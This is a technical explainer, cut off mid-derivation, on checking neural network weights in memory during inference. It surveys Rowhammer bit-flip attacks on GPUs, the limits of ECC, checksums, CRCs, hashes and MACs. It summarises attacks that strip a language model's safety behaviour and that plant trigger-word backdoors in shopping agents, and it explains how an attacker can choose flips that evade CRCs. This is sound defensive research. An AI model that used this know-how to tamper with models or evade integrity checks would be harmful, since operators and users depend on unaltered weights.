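# Hashes, message authentication codes and signatures for checking neural network weights during inference

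## How do weights change in memory after a model is loaded?

A neural network's weights, also called parameters, are the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. A large language model has billions of them, and whoever runs one wants to be sure its weights are the ones the developer released. To let users check the file on disk, the developer typically computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short value that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different data, and signs the hash with a private key. The user's machine checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one, and loads the file if both checks succeed.

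When a model is loaded, the machine copies its weights into memory and works from the copy. Checking that copy while the model runs is separate from checking the stored file. The usual method is to record a reference value for each block of weights while the block is still correct, recompute the value during operation, and raise an alarm if the two differ. The value can be a checksum, which uses a simple public rule designed to detect accidental errors; a cryptographic hash; or a message authentication code (MAC), which only the holder of a secret key can compute and check. How strong the check must be depends on how the weights change and whether anyone is changing them on purpose.

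### How a machine stores weights

Developers usually train models with 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point weights. To save memory, operators often quantize these weights, which means replacing each one with a small integer code and a scale that many weights share. The weight's value is then its code times the scale. *RegionAlign* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tests a typical arrangement, with an 8-bit signed integer for each weight and one 32-bit scale for each output row of a weight matrix.

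In two's complement, the standard format for signed integers, the eight bits b7 to b0 stand for

−128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + 16·b4 + 8·b3 + 4·b2 + 2·b1 + b0

so a code runs from −128 to 127 and the top bit settles the sign. Take a weight with code 5 and scale 0.002. Its bits are 00000101 and its value is 0.010. If the lowest bit flips, the code becomes 4 and the value 0.008, which hardly matters. If the top bit flips, the bits become 10000101, the code becomes −128 + 5 = −123, and the value becomes −0.246. No weight in that row can exceed 0.256 in magnitude, so one flip has turned a weight close to zero into one of the strongest in the row, with the wrong sign. A sign-bit flip always moves the code by 128 steps, half the available range. Four-bit codes run from −8 to 7, two to a byte, and behave the same way: a sign-bit flip turns 3 (0011) into −5 (1011).

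Floating-point weights are more fragile than integer weights because some of their bits hold an exponent. In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.01 into about 655. BF16 has a wider exponent, and Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) point out in *TFL* that the same flip there can produce an infinite value. They write that attackers typically need more flips against integer weights because an 8-bit integer can never leave its range.

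### Why the load-time check does not carry over

A server reads the weights from disk once, at start-up, and keeps them in memory for as long as it runs, which can be weeks. Nothing in normal operation writes to the weights during that time. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and for each token the processor reads the weights of every layer it uses. For a model with 8 billion 8-bit weights, that is up to 8 GB per token.

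Loaded weights are stored in DRAM, which holds each bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row of cells many times a second by reading the row and writing it back. If a bit has flipped, refresh writes back the wrong value, and the error enters every later computation that uses the weight until someone reloads the model. The file on disk is still correct, so hashing it again does not detect the change.

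Memory access rights do little to stop Rowhammer attacks, in which a program accesses its own rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The attacker can change weights stored there without writing to them, so the operating system has no forbidden write to block.

### How few flips it takes

The earliest work was on image classifiers. Researchers computed how strongly each weight affects the network's error and flipped the bits with the largest effect. According to Guo and colleagues, a few of these flips substantially reduced accuracy.

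Guo and colleagues collect results showing that a few bit flips can seriously damage language models, which many expected to hold up better because of their size and redundancy. The SBFA attack severely compromises Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion weights, by flipping one bit. GenBFA makes a language model malfunction with three flips. PrisonBreak removes a model's safety behaviour with fewer than 25, so that it produces harmful content on request.

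Attacks that flip one or three bits tend to leave a model that produces nonsense, which users notice. Guo and colleagues' own attack, TFL, is meant to be harder to notice. With fewer than 50 flips, it makes a model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question (in their example, that William Henry Harrison was the first president of the United States) while leaving its other answers mostly intact.

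Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, extend this to agents, systems in which a language model calls outside tools over several steps. They flipped bits in six models with 8-bit weights so that a trigger word in the user's request, such as "sneakers", led a shopping agent to recommend the attacker's brand. This worked in 92.6% to 99.2% of cases, depending on the model, and the agents still scored 90% to 100% on requests without the trigger. A variant of the attack changes which shopping platform the agent calls but not the final recommendation. An operator who watches only the answers is unlikely to notice this, which is one of the main reasons to check the weights themselves.

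These attacks assume that the attacker has the model's exact weights, which is easy for any model whose weights are public, and can flip exactly the bits that the search picked. *RegionAlign* shows how much the damage depends on which bits the attacker can flip. Wang, Larson and colleagues reordered a model's weights in memory, without changing any value, so that damaging bits fell inside one block of 4,096 bytes. A single flip in that block then raised the perplexity of StableLM2-1.6B, a small language model, from 11.53 to 68.29. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.) With the original order, the most damaging flip that the search found in the same block left perplexity near 11.5.

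The researchers applied those flips in software. They also tried a physical method, aiming electromagnetic pulses at an NVIDIA Jetson computer. The pulses corrupted 8-bit weights in memory, in bursts of several bits, but none of 2,500 attempts hit the part of the model chosen in advance.

### Bit flips on real GPUs

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and until 2025 nobody had shown Rowhammer flips on a discrete GPU, one with its own memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports eight flips across four banks (independent blocks of a memory chip) of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory that cloud providers also rent out. The assumed attacker has ordinary user rights and shares the card with the victim. Some of the flips could land on the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight, and one such flip cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56%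 to 80%. The project page reports no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a server card with HBM (high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in data-centre cards).

Three later attacks, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, went beyond damaging models. They corrupted the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which program can reach which memory, and from there took control of the host computer. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the RTX 3060, a consumer card, is also vulnerable.

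All of these produced few flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, changed that in August 2026. Their comparison, with error correction switched off, looks like this:

| Attack | Card | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
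| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The GPUThor rows are extrapolated from four banks per card, which the team attacked for 24 hours each. Those banks hold half a gigabyte on the A6000 and a quarter of a gigabyte on the others. The banks of a card were about equally vulnerable, so the extrapolation seems fair. Cards differ a good deal, though. When the team ran the older GPUHammer attack on the same four cards, it found 658 flips on the A5000 and about 20 on each of the others. GPUThor produced about one flip per second on the A5000.

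It is unclear whether these Rowhammer attacks work on the cards that serve the largest models. Lin and colleagues saw no flips when they tried GPUThor on an A30 with HBM2 memory, several newer cards of NVIDIA's Ada generation and a few others. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA saw none on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e memory. I would not call these memories immune, since the attack was tuned to one kind of GDDR6. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite measurements in which HBM2 cells flipped on a laboratory test bench after roughly 20,000 accesses to a neighbouring row.

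### What ordinary error correction does

Memory makers dealt with random bit flips long before Rowhammer. The standard remedy is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data to correct a few flipped bits and detect somewhat more. NVIDIA's workstation cards offer the common type, which corrects one flipped bit in a chunk of data and detects two.

In the textbook version, the bits of a chunk are numbered from 1. On each read, the memory controller uses the check bits to compute the exclusive-or (binary addition without carrying) of the positions of all flipped bits, and to determine whether the number of flips is odd or even.

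- One flip, at position 6: the result is 6 and odd. The controller turns bit 6 back.
- Two flips, at 3 and 5: the result is again 6, but even. The controller reports an error that it cannot repair.
- Three flips, at 3, 5 and 9: the result is 15 and odd, exactly as for a single flip at position 15. The controller inverts bit 15, which was correct, and records a successful repair. Four bits are now wrong.

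NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues infer from the behaviour of an A6000 that one check byte protects 16 bytes of data, or sixteen 8-bit weights. Eight check bits are one too few to correct every single flip and detect every double flip among 128 data bits, so either the inferred layout is incomplete or some double flips go undetected. They also saw the card log a triple flip as a corrected error and add a fourth wrong bit.

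With ECC off, the four cards together produced about 189,000 bit flips. These included 387 cases of two flips in the same 16-byte chunk and only two cases of three. With ECC on, the A6000 had 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption across four banks. The team could test only the A6000 with ECC on, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them enable it.

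An uncorrectable error is visible because the card stops every running program and needs a reset. An attacker who causes about one an hour can therefore keep a server from doing useful work. However, GPU programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds after the card detects the error, and they can use the corrupted data during that time. This breaks the rule of verify before use, under which data enter a computation only after passing their check.

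Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to gain full administrator rights on the host. The IOMMU, the hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, had to be off for the attack through uncorrectable errors, but the attack through silent corruption worked even with it on.

NVIDIA has changed its advice accordingly. In July 2025 it wrote that researchers had shown that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000 to Gain Host*, 2026). It issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, summarises the new notice as saying that operators should combine ECC with IOMMU isolation, should not treat ECC as a complete mitigation by itself, and cannot fully fix the problem with a driver update.

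ECC also takes up 6.25% of memory and slows the GPU by up to 10%, which helps explain why several cloud services leave it off. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC inside the memory chips turn it on automatically. Lin and colleagues expect multi-bit flips to defeat this kind of ECC too, though they have not shown it on a GPU.

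### Four opponents

A check on weights may face any of four opponents, and one that stops the weakest may be useless against the strongest.

- Random faults come from radiation, ageing cells or electrical noise, and have no aim. In an 8-bit weight only one random flip in eight hits the sign bit. ECC exists for this case, and a check has only to make it unlikely that an accidental pattern slips through.
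- An attacker who flips bits without regard to the check picks them purely for their effect on the model. The language-model attacks described above are of this kind: their searches weigh damage, stealth in the answers and the number of flips, and take no account of any stored tag (the short value that a checker compares with a freshly computed one).
- A scheme-aware attacker knows the checking algorithm and which weights share a tag, but none of its secrets, and looks for flips that do damage and leave the tag unchanged. Lin and colleagues have in effect played this part against ECC, working out an undocumented code and then finding flips that it mishandles. The supply of flips matters a great deal here. Eight on a card leave almost no choice, while 100,000 per gigabyte leave plenty.
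- An attacker who can read and write all external memory, meaning every memory chip outside the processor itself, can alter the weights and any tags stored beside them. Such an attacker can also replay, which means putting back old data together with its old, valid tag. A hostile administrator may have this power, as may someone with probes on the memory wiring. So may a Rowhammer attacker who has corrupted the page tables. Encrypting the memory does not settle the matter, because a fault in the encrypted data can still decrypt to wrong weights, as Wang, Larson and colleagues note for AES-XTS, a common memory-encryption mode.

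## What do cheap checksums catch, and what do they miss?

The simplest way to detect a changed weight is to add up a block of weights, store the total, and compare it with a new total later. Engineers have used similar checks on network messages and memory for decades because they need little computation. These checks detect random faults well and also catch many attacks designed without them in mind. An attacker who knows about the check can often evade it by making changes that cancel out in the sum.

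### How the checksums work

A checksum covers a segment, a block of weights that share one tag. Suppose the segment holds n weights, w1 to wn, each an 8-bit integer.

- The additive checksum is S = (w1 + w2 + … + wn) mod 2^b, where b is the number of bits that the checker keeps, usually 8, 16 or 32.
- The XOR checksum is X = w1 ⊕ w2 ⊕ … ⊕ wn, where ⊕ is the exclusive-or of each bit position separately. The top bit of X, for example, records whether the number of ones among the weights' top bits is even or odd.
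- The cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the segment as one long row of bits and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial M(x). The tag is the remainder R(x) = x^r · M(x) mod G(x), where G(x) is a fixed public polynomial of degree r. The coefficients follow binary arithmetic without carries, so 1 + 1 = 0. The most common version, CRC-32, comes from the Ethernet standard and has a 32-bit remainder.

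A segment with the four 8-bit weights 12, −7, 100 and 35 has a sum of 140 and an XOR of 10110010. If the sign bit of 12 flips, the weight becomes −116, the sum drops to 12 and the XOR becomes 00110010, so both checksums detect the error. If the sign bit of −7 also flips, that weight becomes 121, the sum returns to 140 and the XOR returns to 10110010. Both checksums then miss the errors, even though the two weights that were closest to zero now have the largest magnitudes in the segment.

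Flips in the same direction cancel less easily. If the sign bits of 12 and 100 flip, the weights become −116 and −28, which lowers the sum by 256. A 16-bit sum catches this change, but an 8-bit sum misses it because it drops multiples of 256. The XOR misses any two flips in the same bit position, whatever their direction.

A CRC does much better on such pairs. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists an 8-bit CRC that detects every pattern of up to three flips in as many as 119 bits of data, which is more than the 32 bits in the four weights here.

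### Accidental errors

Koopman and colleagues compared the checks by how many flips each is certain to detect and how often it misses a larger number. For 32-bit tags over 1,024 bits of data, their results look like this:

| Check | Flips it always detects | Random pairs of flips it misses |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 3.0% |
| Additive | 1 | 1.6% |
| Fletcher | up to 2 | none |
| CRC-32 | up to 4 | none |
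| Ideal hash | none guaranteed | about 1 in 4.3 billion |

The additive checksum catches more errors than the XOR because two flips in the same direction at the same bit position carry into the next position. The carry from the top position is lost, so the additive checksum protects that position no better than an XOR does. In an 8-bit sum of 8-bit weights, the top position holds the sign bits, which matter most. The additive checksum's miss rate also depends on the data, and the table gives the worst case, an even mix of zeros and ones.

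Plain sums and XORs ignore order, so if a faulty copy swaps 12 and −7, neither checksum changes. The Fletcher checksum keeps a second total that adds up the successive values of the first, so a weight's position affects the result. CRCs also detect most such swaps.

CRC-32's guarantees hold for any data but weaken as the segment grows. It detects every pattern of up to four flips in 2,974 bits (371 weights of 8 bits), up to three in 91,607 bits (about 11,450 weights) and up to two in roughly 537 MB. With many flips, it misses about one pattern in 4.3 billion, as an ideal 32-bit hash would. For a 4,096-byte segment, a four-byte tag therefore detects every pattern of up to three flips and adds 0.1% to storage.

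Memory faults can come in clusters. CRC-32 detects any burst that fits within 32 consecutive bits, but Koopman and colleagues point out that one radiation particle can hit four cells in two neighbouring rows, and those cells may be far apart in the data. In that case, only the CRC's guarantee to detect up to a certain number of flips helps, which is a reason to use short segments. For random faults, I see little reason to use anything more elaborate than a CRC. A cryptographic hash cut to 32 bits would be slightly worse, because it isn't guaranteed to detect even a single flip.

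### Attackers who ignore the check

A checksum also catches most attackers who choose which bits to flip only for the damage it does. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) ran a standard attack of this kind 100 times on each of two image classifiers, with 10 flips each time. All 1,000 flips on ResNet-20 hit sign bits, as did 913 of 1,000 on ResNet-18. Nearly every flip was alone in its small group of weights, and a full sum, XOR or CRC over a group always detects a lone flip.

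*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) describes an attack that plants a hidden trigger in an image classifier. To suit real memory chips, it flips at most one bit in each 4,096-byte page. Guarding a few sensitive layers is therefore less effective against it, but an ordinary checksum on every page would catch each flip.

Some attacks already evade checks for outlier weights. *SBFA* (2025), which can cripple a large language model with one bit flip, accepts only flips that keep the altered weight between the smallest and largest normal weights of its layer. A checksum would still catch such a flip, because any single flip changes the checksum, however little it changes the weight.

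### Why a CRC does not stop a scheme-aware attacker

The CRC's good record against accidents rests on its being linear, and this is also its weakness. Write m for the bits of the segment and e for a flip pattern, with a 1 wherever a bit flips. The altered segment is m ⊕ e. Every CRC has the form

CRC(m) = L(m) ⊕ s

where s is a constant that depends on the starting value and the length, and L is the remainder calculation itself. Because binary polynomial arithmetic has no carries, L(m ⊕ e) = L(m) ⊕ L(e). It follows that

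CRC(m ⊕ e) = CRC(m) ⊕ L(e)

The tag stays the same exactly when L(e) = 0. This condition does not depend on the weights, so a pattern e that goes undetected in one segment goes undetected in every segment of the same length. It does not depend on the constant s either, so a secret starting value does not improve detection.

A toy CRC has seven data bits and the generator G(x) = x³ + x + 1. Flipping a data bit XORs a fixed remainder into the tag. The remainders for the seven positions are 011, 110, 111, 101, 001, 010 and 100. Flipping the first two bits changes the tag by 011 ⊕ 110 = 101, so the check detects the error. Flipping the fourth bit as well changes the tag by 011 ⊕ 110 ⊕ 101 = 000, so the check misses the error.

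Now suppose the attacker can flip k particular cells in one segment. There are 2^k ways to choose which of them to flip, and L turns each choice into one of at most 2^32 values. Because L is linear, at least 2^(k−32) of the choices give zero. One of these is to flip nothing. Once k exceeds 32, that leaves at least

2^(k−32) − 1

patterns that change the weights and leave the tag alone. With 33 cells there is at least one, with 40 at least 255, and with 64 more than four billion. Finding them takes ordinary linear algebra, the method for solving simultaneous equations. A typical pattern uses about half the available cells, so hiding damage costs extra flips, but many of these can land on low-order bits that hardly affect the model.

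Segment size therefore matters a great deal. The GPUThor experiments of Lin and colleagues, with error correction off, imply about 114,000 flippable bits per gigabyte on an RTX A6000. If these are spread evenly, a 4,096-byte segment contains fewer than one flippable bit on average, while a 250 MB layer under a single CRC-32 contains more than 28,000. On the most vulnerable card in that study, the small segment averages only about 1.5. An attacker with so few bits to choose from will probably find no pattern of flips that works.

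This protection works only while attacks produce few flips, and GPUThor already produced far more than earlier attacks. Vulnerable cells may also cluster, and an attacker may be able to place the weights in the weakest rows. However, *ROBBIN* (2026) notes that the flippable bits differ from device to device, which makes it hard to guarantee that a planned set of flips will work on a given target.

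Checksums don't protect against an attacker who can write to memory freely, because the checksum rule is public and anyone can compute a matching tag for altered weights. If the tag is kept in the same memory as the weights, an attacker who can only flip bits can target the tag's bits too.

### Adding a secret to the sum

*RADAR* is designed to need little computation, like a plain sum, while making it hard to choose bit flips that cancel out. The machine adds up a group of 8-bit weights but keeps only two bits of the total, those that stand for 128 and 256. The first changes whenever an odd number of sign bits flip, and the second catches two sign-bit flips in the same direction. The weights in each group lie some distance apart in memory, and that distance can be secret. A secret 16-bit key for each layer also determines which weights to negate before adding. The reference bits are stored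 in on-chip memory, which Li and colleagues assume the attacker cannot reach.

A two-bit checksum per group takes little storage and computation. For ResNet-18 with 512 weights in a group, Li and colleagues needed 5.6 KB of reference bits and added 1.8% to the running time on a simulated Arm processor. A 13-bit CRC over the same groups needed 36.4 KB and added 9.7%, so they rejected it.

In the example, the total of 140 gives 1 for the 128 bit and 0 for the 256 bit. Flipping the sign bits of 12 and −7 leaves both bits unchanged because the two changes to the total cancel. If the key negates only one of the two weights, however, the changes add up to 256, and the 256 bit changes, which reveals the attack. An attacker who does not know the key therefore has an even chance of escaping detection with such a pair, provided both weights are in the same group. If they are in different groups, each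 flip is alone in its group and the check detects both.

Li and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 with an attacker who did not know the secrets. The attacker made the usual ten bit flips, plus ten more chosen to cancel their effect on the checksum. Detection fell sharply when groups consisted of neighbouring weights, but stayed near the level for the ordinary attack when each group's weights were spread out.

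The other way to evade *RADAR* is to avoid flipping sign bits. *Don't Knock!* claims that its attack could do this, but does not test the claim. It estimates that covering all eight bits of each weight would raise the time overhead on ResNet-20 to about 40%. Li and colleagues had already argued that flips one position lower do less damage, so that an attacker needs about 30 of them to match 10 sign flips, and that a third stored bit would catch them. Needing 30 flips was a serious obstacle in 2021. It is less of one on a card where an attack produces a flip every second, although the attacker still needs flips in the right places.

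A search of arXiv found no independent test of an attack designed to change model weights without failing a checksum, but there is evidence from other fields. *Bit-Flipping Attack Exploration and Countermeasure in 5G Network* (2025) shows that someone who cannot read an encrypted message can flip one bit of it and one bit of its additive checksum, and have the altered message accepted about half the time. The attack doesn't always work because the attacker doesn't know the original bits. An attacker on a public model knows them all and would not have to guess. The closest case in GPU memory is GPUThor's success against error correction. I take the lack of published attacks on weight checksums as a sign that few people have tried, since few operators are known to use them.

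An attacker can also target the compiled program instead of the weights. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) describes an attack that flips bits in the code a compiler generates from a model. The attack needed 1.4 flips on average, compared with 12 to 24 for earlier attacks on weights. Because the weights don't change, no check on them, including a cryptographic hash, would detect the attack.

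*RADAR*'s sum is not a MAC, despite its secrets. A MAC has to make any change fail the check, except with negligible probability, even if the attacker knows everything but the key. Two stored bits cannot do that, because a random change to a group passes one time in four. Many small changes also pass without the attacker having to guess the key. If the second-highest bit of 12 flips in the example, the weight becomes 76 and the total 204, and both stored bits stay the same. The key is also only 16 bits long. Li and colleagues consider its 65,536 possible values sufficient, but those bits have to cover a group of up to 512 weights, so they presumably repeat, and weights at the same point in the cycle are then treated the same way. An attacker who learned the grouping could change pairs of those weights so that the changes cancel, without knowing any of the key.

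## When is a plain hash enough, and when is a secret key needed?

A CRC fails against an attacker who knows the scheme, because the attacker can solve its equations to find a set of bit flips that leaves the tag unchanged. Nobody has found such a shortcut for a good cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, the most common one, turns data of any length into 256 bits. Changing one input bit changes about half of the output bits, and nobody can predict which without running the function. But the function is public, so an attacker can run it too. How much that helps the attacker depends on where the operator keeps the tags, how long they are and who supplied the weights.

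### Three security properties

A running server relies mainly on second-preimage resistance. The correct weights are fixed, so the attacker has to find different data with the same hash. If the hash has n bits, each altered version matches with probability 1/2^n, so the attacker expects to try about 2^n versions.

Collision resistance matters when an attacker can choose both inputs. Among q inputs there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair with the same hash is a collision, so a collision becomes likely once q is near 2^(n/2) for an n-bit hash. For a 32-bit hash that takes about 77,000 inputs, while finding a second preimage takes about 4.3 billion.

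*Hash Functions*, a page by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives SHA-256 a strength of 128 bits against collisions, meaning that finding one takes about 2^128 steps. SHA-256's strength against second preimages is 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of 64-byte blocks in the message, because a long message passes through many intermediate states and an attacker can try to match any of them. A 4,096-byte segment has 2^6 blocks, which leaves 250 bits. A 70 GB model under a single hash has about 2^30 blocks, which leaves about 226 bits. SHA3-256, a newer design, keeps the full 256 bits at any length.

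*Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a NIST draft (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024), defines a MAC as unforgeable if an attacker who has seen many messages with their valid tags, but does not have the key, cannot produce a new valid pair of message and tag. This applies to any new message, even a meaningless one, so an unforgeable MAC rules out the small undetected changes that RADAR's two-bit sums allow. It does not stop an attacker from restoring an old message with its valid tag, so preventing replay takes further measures.

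### When collisions matter

An attacker who wants to use a collision must prepare two versions of the weights before anyone records the reference value. Suppose a contractor builds a harmless and a harmful version of a fine-tuned model with the same hash. The contractor delivers the harmless one, and the operator tests it and records its hash. The contractor can later swap in the harmful version, and every hash check will pass. An attacker who arrives after the operator has recorded the hash of someone else's weights cannot use a collision and needs a second preimage.

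How short a hash can safely be depends on who supplies the weights. If SHA-256 is cut to 128 bits, finding a second preimage still takes about 2^128 tries, which is out of reach, but finding a collision takes only about 2^64, which a well-funded attacker could manage. So 16 bytes are enough for weights from a developer the operator trusts, but weights from a stranger need the full 32. NIST disallowed SHA-1, a 160-bit hash, for digital signatures at the end of 2013 because researchers had found a way to produce collisions with less work than its length suggests.

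An operator can also remove the risk by choosing a random value after the weights arrive and prepending it to them before hashing. Two sets of weights that collided under the plain hash then no longer match, except by chance. Rogaway and Shrimpton's *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* splits the usual notions of hash security into seven definitions, which differ in which values the attacker may choose and which are random.

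### Why an unkeyed hash can be enough

A plain hash may be enough if the operator can keep the reference values somewhere the attacker cannot alter, such as memory inside the processor.

1. While the weights w are still correct, the checker computes r = H(w) and stores r out of the attacker's reach.
2. The attacker changes the weights to w′.
3. The checker computes H(w′) and compares it with r.
4. The check passes only if H(w′) = H(w), which makes w′ a second preimage.
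5. With full-length SHA-256, finding one takes at least 2^226 steps, even for a 70 GB segment. A machine that made a billion billion tries per second would need about 10^50 seconds.

None of these steps depends on a secret, so the check works even if the attacker knows the function, the weights and r. A key would add nothing here, and the operator would have to keep it secret. The operator must still protect the integrity of r and of the code that makes the comparison.

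The tags may not fit in protected memory. With 4,096-byte segments, a 70 GB model has about 17 million tags, which take up 547 MB at 32 bytes each, far more than a GPU's caches hold. Segments of one megabyte (2^20 bytes) reduce the total to 2.1 MB, but then the checker must read a whole megabyte before it can approve any of it. A hash tree, which hashes the hashes until one remains, leaves only 32 bytes to protect but requires extra reads. Otherwise the operator must move the tags into external memory or shorten them, and either choice can make a key necessary.

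### Tags within the attacker's reach

If the reference hash r is stored in the same memory as the weights, an attacker who can write to that memory can change the weights to w′ and replace r with H(w′). A longer hash does not prevent this, and a checksum has the same weakness.

An attacker who can flip only certain bits would find it much harder to forge a matching tag. The hashes of w and w′ differ in about 128 of 256 positions, and the attacker would have to flip exactly those bits. The GPUThor results of Lin and colleagues imply about 114,000 flippable bits per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 with error correction off. At that rate, only about one 32-byte tag in 300 contains a flippable bit. An unkeyed SHA-256 tag beside the weights would therefore detect the Rowhammer attacks on models described earlier. However, the same team went on to take over the host computer, and an attacker with that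 much control can rewrite the tags. A key is the right precaution wherever such an attacker is plausible.

### Short tags and offline search

Cutting the hash to 32 bits saves seven-eighths of the space but lets an attacker search offline for an altered segment that passes the check, even if the tags are stored safely inside the processor. The weights of an open model are public, so the attacker can compute any segment's tag even if the operator keeps the tags secret, then hash altered versions of that segment until the first 32 bits match. This takes 2^32 tries on average. With 4,096-byte segments, one processor core hashing 2 GB per second can make that many tries in about 2.4 hours, and many cores can share the work. The operator can't detect the search because none of it happens on the server, and the altered segment passes the check the first time it is used.

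As with a CRC, an attacker who can flip only certain cells needs more than 32 of them in one segment before a match becomes likely. The short hash prevents the attacker from finding a match with simple algebra, but 2^32 tries take so little computation that this hardly slows the attack.

A secret key forces the attacker to guess online. Nobody without the key can compute the tag of an altered segment, so the only way to test a guess is to put the altered weights into the running server and wait for its check. With a 32-bit tag, each attempt passes with probability 1 in 4.3 billion, and each failure can raise an alarm. At one attempt per second, the attacker would need about 136 years on average. For a 4,096-byte segment and an attacker who can write to all external memory, the cases compare like this:

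| Tag | Where it lies | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256, 256 bits | inside the processor | about 2^250 steps, offline |
| SHA-256, 256 bits | beside the weights | one hash computation |
| SHA-256 cut to 32 bits | inside the processor | about 2^32 hash computations, offline |
| MAC cut to 32 bits | either place | about 2^32 attempts on the running server |

The last row holds only if the operator reacts to failures. A server that reloads the segment after each failed check without raising an alarm gives the attacker unlimited guesses, and an attacker targeting a thousand such servers at once would expect to succeed in about 50 days. But a server that shuts down at the first failure is easy for an attacker to take offline, and radiation will cause occasional failures even without an attacker. Counting failures over time is a sensible compromise.

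Sönmez Turan and Brandão give a rule for how many failed checks to allow before retiring a key. If tags have λ bits and an attacker may fail 2^t times, the chance of a forgery is 2^(t−λ). With 64-bit tags and an accepted risk of 2^−40, the operator can allow 2^24 failures, or about 17 million. With 32-bit tags and a risk of one in a million, the limit is about 4,000. Their draft sets a minimum of 32 bits and asks for a careful risk analysis below 64. For weights, 64 bits looks like the natural choice. At that length, 17 million tags take 137 MB, compared with 547 MB for 256-bit tags, and random faults are very unlikely to reach the failure limit.

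### Keyed hashes

Adding a key K to SHA-256 by computing H(K‖w), where ‖ joins two strings, has a known flaw. SHA-256 reads its input block by block and outputs its complete internal state after the last block, so anyone who has the tag can continue from there and compute a valid tag for the same data with more data attached. A checker that accepts only segments of one fixed length would reject the longer message, but a standard design has to be safe in general.

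HMAC, which Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti designed in the 1990s, closes the gap by hashing twice:

HMAC(K, w) = H((K0 ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K0 ⊕ ipad) ‖ w))

K0 is the key padded to the length of one block, and ipad and opad are two fixed patterns (the bytes 0x36 and 0x5C, repeated). The attacker never sees the inner hash, so they cannot continue the computation from it. Sönmez Turan and Brandão require a key of at least 128 bits and estimate that HMAC with SHA-256 has 128 bits of security against forgery. NIST has proposed withdrawing the older HMAC standard, FIPS 198-1, and moving its content into their document.

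HMAC's second hash adds very little work on segments of useful size. Plain SHA-256 processes a 4,096-byte segment in 65 steps of 64 bytes, the last of which holds padding. HMAC adds three steps, but two of them depend only on the key, so the checker can compute them once and keep the results secret. Each segment then takes 66 steps, about 1.5% more computation than plain SHA-256.

KMAC, also approved by NIST, uses the function behind SHA-3. That function never outputs its whole internal state, so KMAC can put the key in front of the data without the flaw described above. BLAKE3 is a fast hash that NIST has not standardized. Its keyed mode replaces the function's fixed starting value with a 32-byte key. BLAKE3 suits large weight files because it splits the data into 1,024-byte chunks that separate cores can hash at the same time. An operator who must use approved algorithms can use HMAC, KMAC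 or CMAC, which is built on the AES cipher.

### Encrypting a checksum does not make it a MAC

Many processors already encrypt their memory, but this encryption does not make up for a CRC's lack of a secret key, as Mouha and Dworkin (2023) explain in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*. In counter mode, a common way to encrypt, the cipher produces a secret stream of bits and XORs it with the data. Flipping a stored bit flips the same bit after decryption, so an attacker can still flip the sign bit of a chosen weight.

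The CRC gives no protection there, because an attacker who flips the pattern e in the weights knows that the CRC will change by L(e), regardless of the weights or the secret stream. The attacker can then flip the pattern L(e) in the encrypted CRC so that it matches the altered weights. Other ways of encrypting make this attack less direct but do not guarantee protection. Version 1.5 of the SSH remote-login protocol relied on an encrypted CRC, and Mouha and Dworkin cite a published attack on it. They conclude that this kind of encryption also needs a proper MAC.

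### Polynomial MACs

The secret belongs inside the function that combines the weights. GMAC, the authentication part of the widely used AES-GCM encryption scheme, does this with a function that is linear just like a CRC. The checker splits the segment into L blocks of 16 bytes, X1 to XL, and computes

h(X) = X1·H^L ⊕ X2·H^(L−1) ⊕ … ⊕ XL·H

Here H is a secret 128-bit value, and the multiplication takes place in a finite field, a number system with exactly 2^128 elements in which division also works. The tag is T = h(X) ⊕ s, where s is a secret mask that the checker uses for one segment only. NIST's *Special Publication 800-38D*, the GCM standard, obtains both H and s by encrypting public values with AES. (GMAC also appends a block that records the length of the data, which changes the figures below only slightly.)

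Nobody needs to assume that h is hard to invert. If the attacker changes the blocks by E1 to EL and the tag by D, the check passes exactly when

E1·H^L ⊕ E2·H^(L−1) ⊕ … ⊕ EL·H = D

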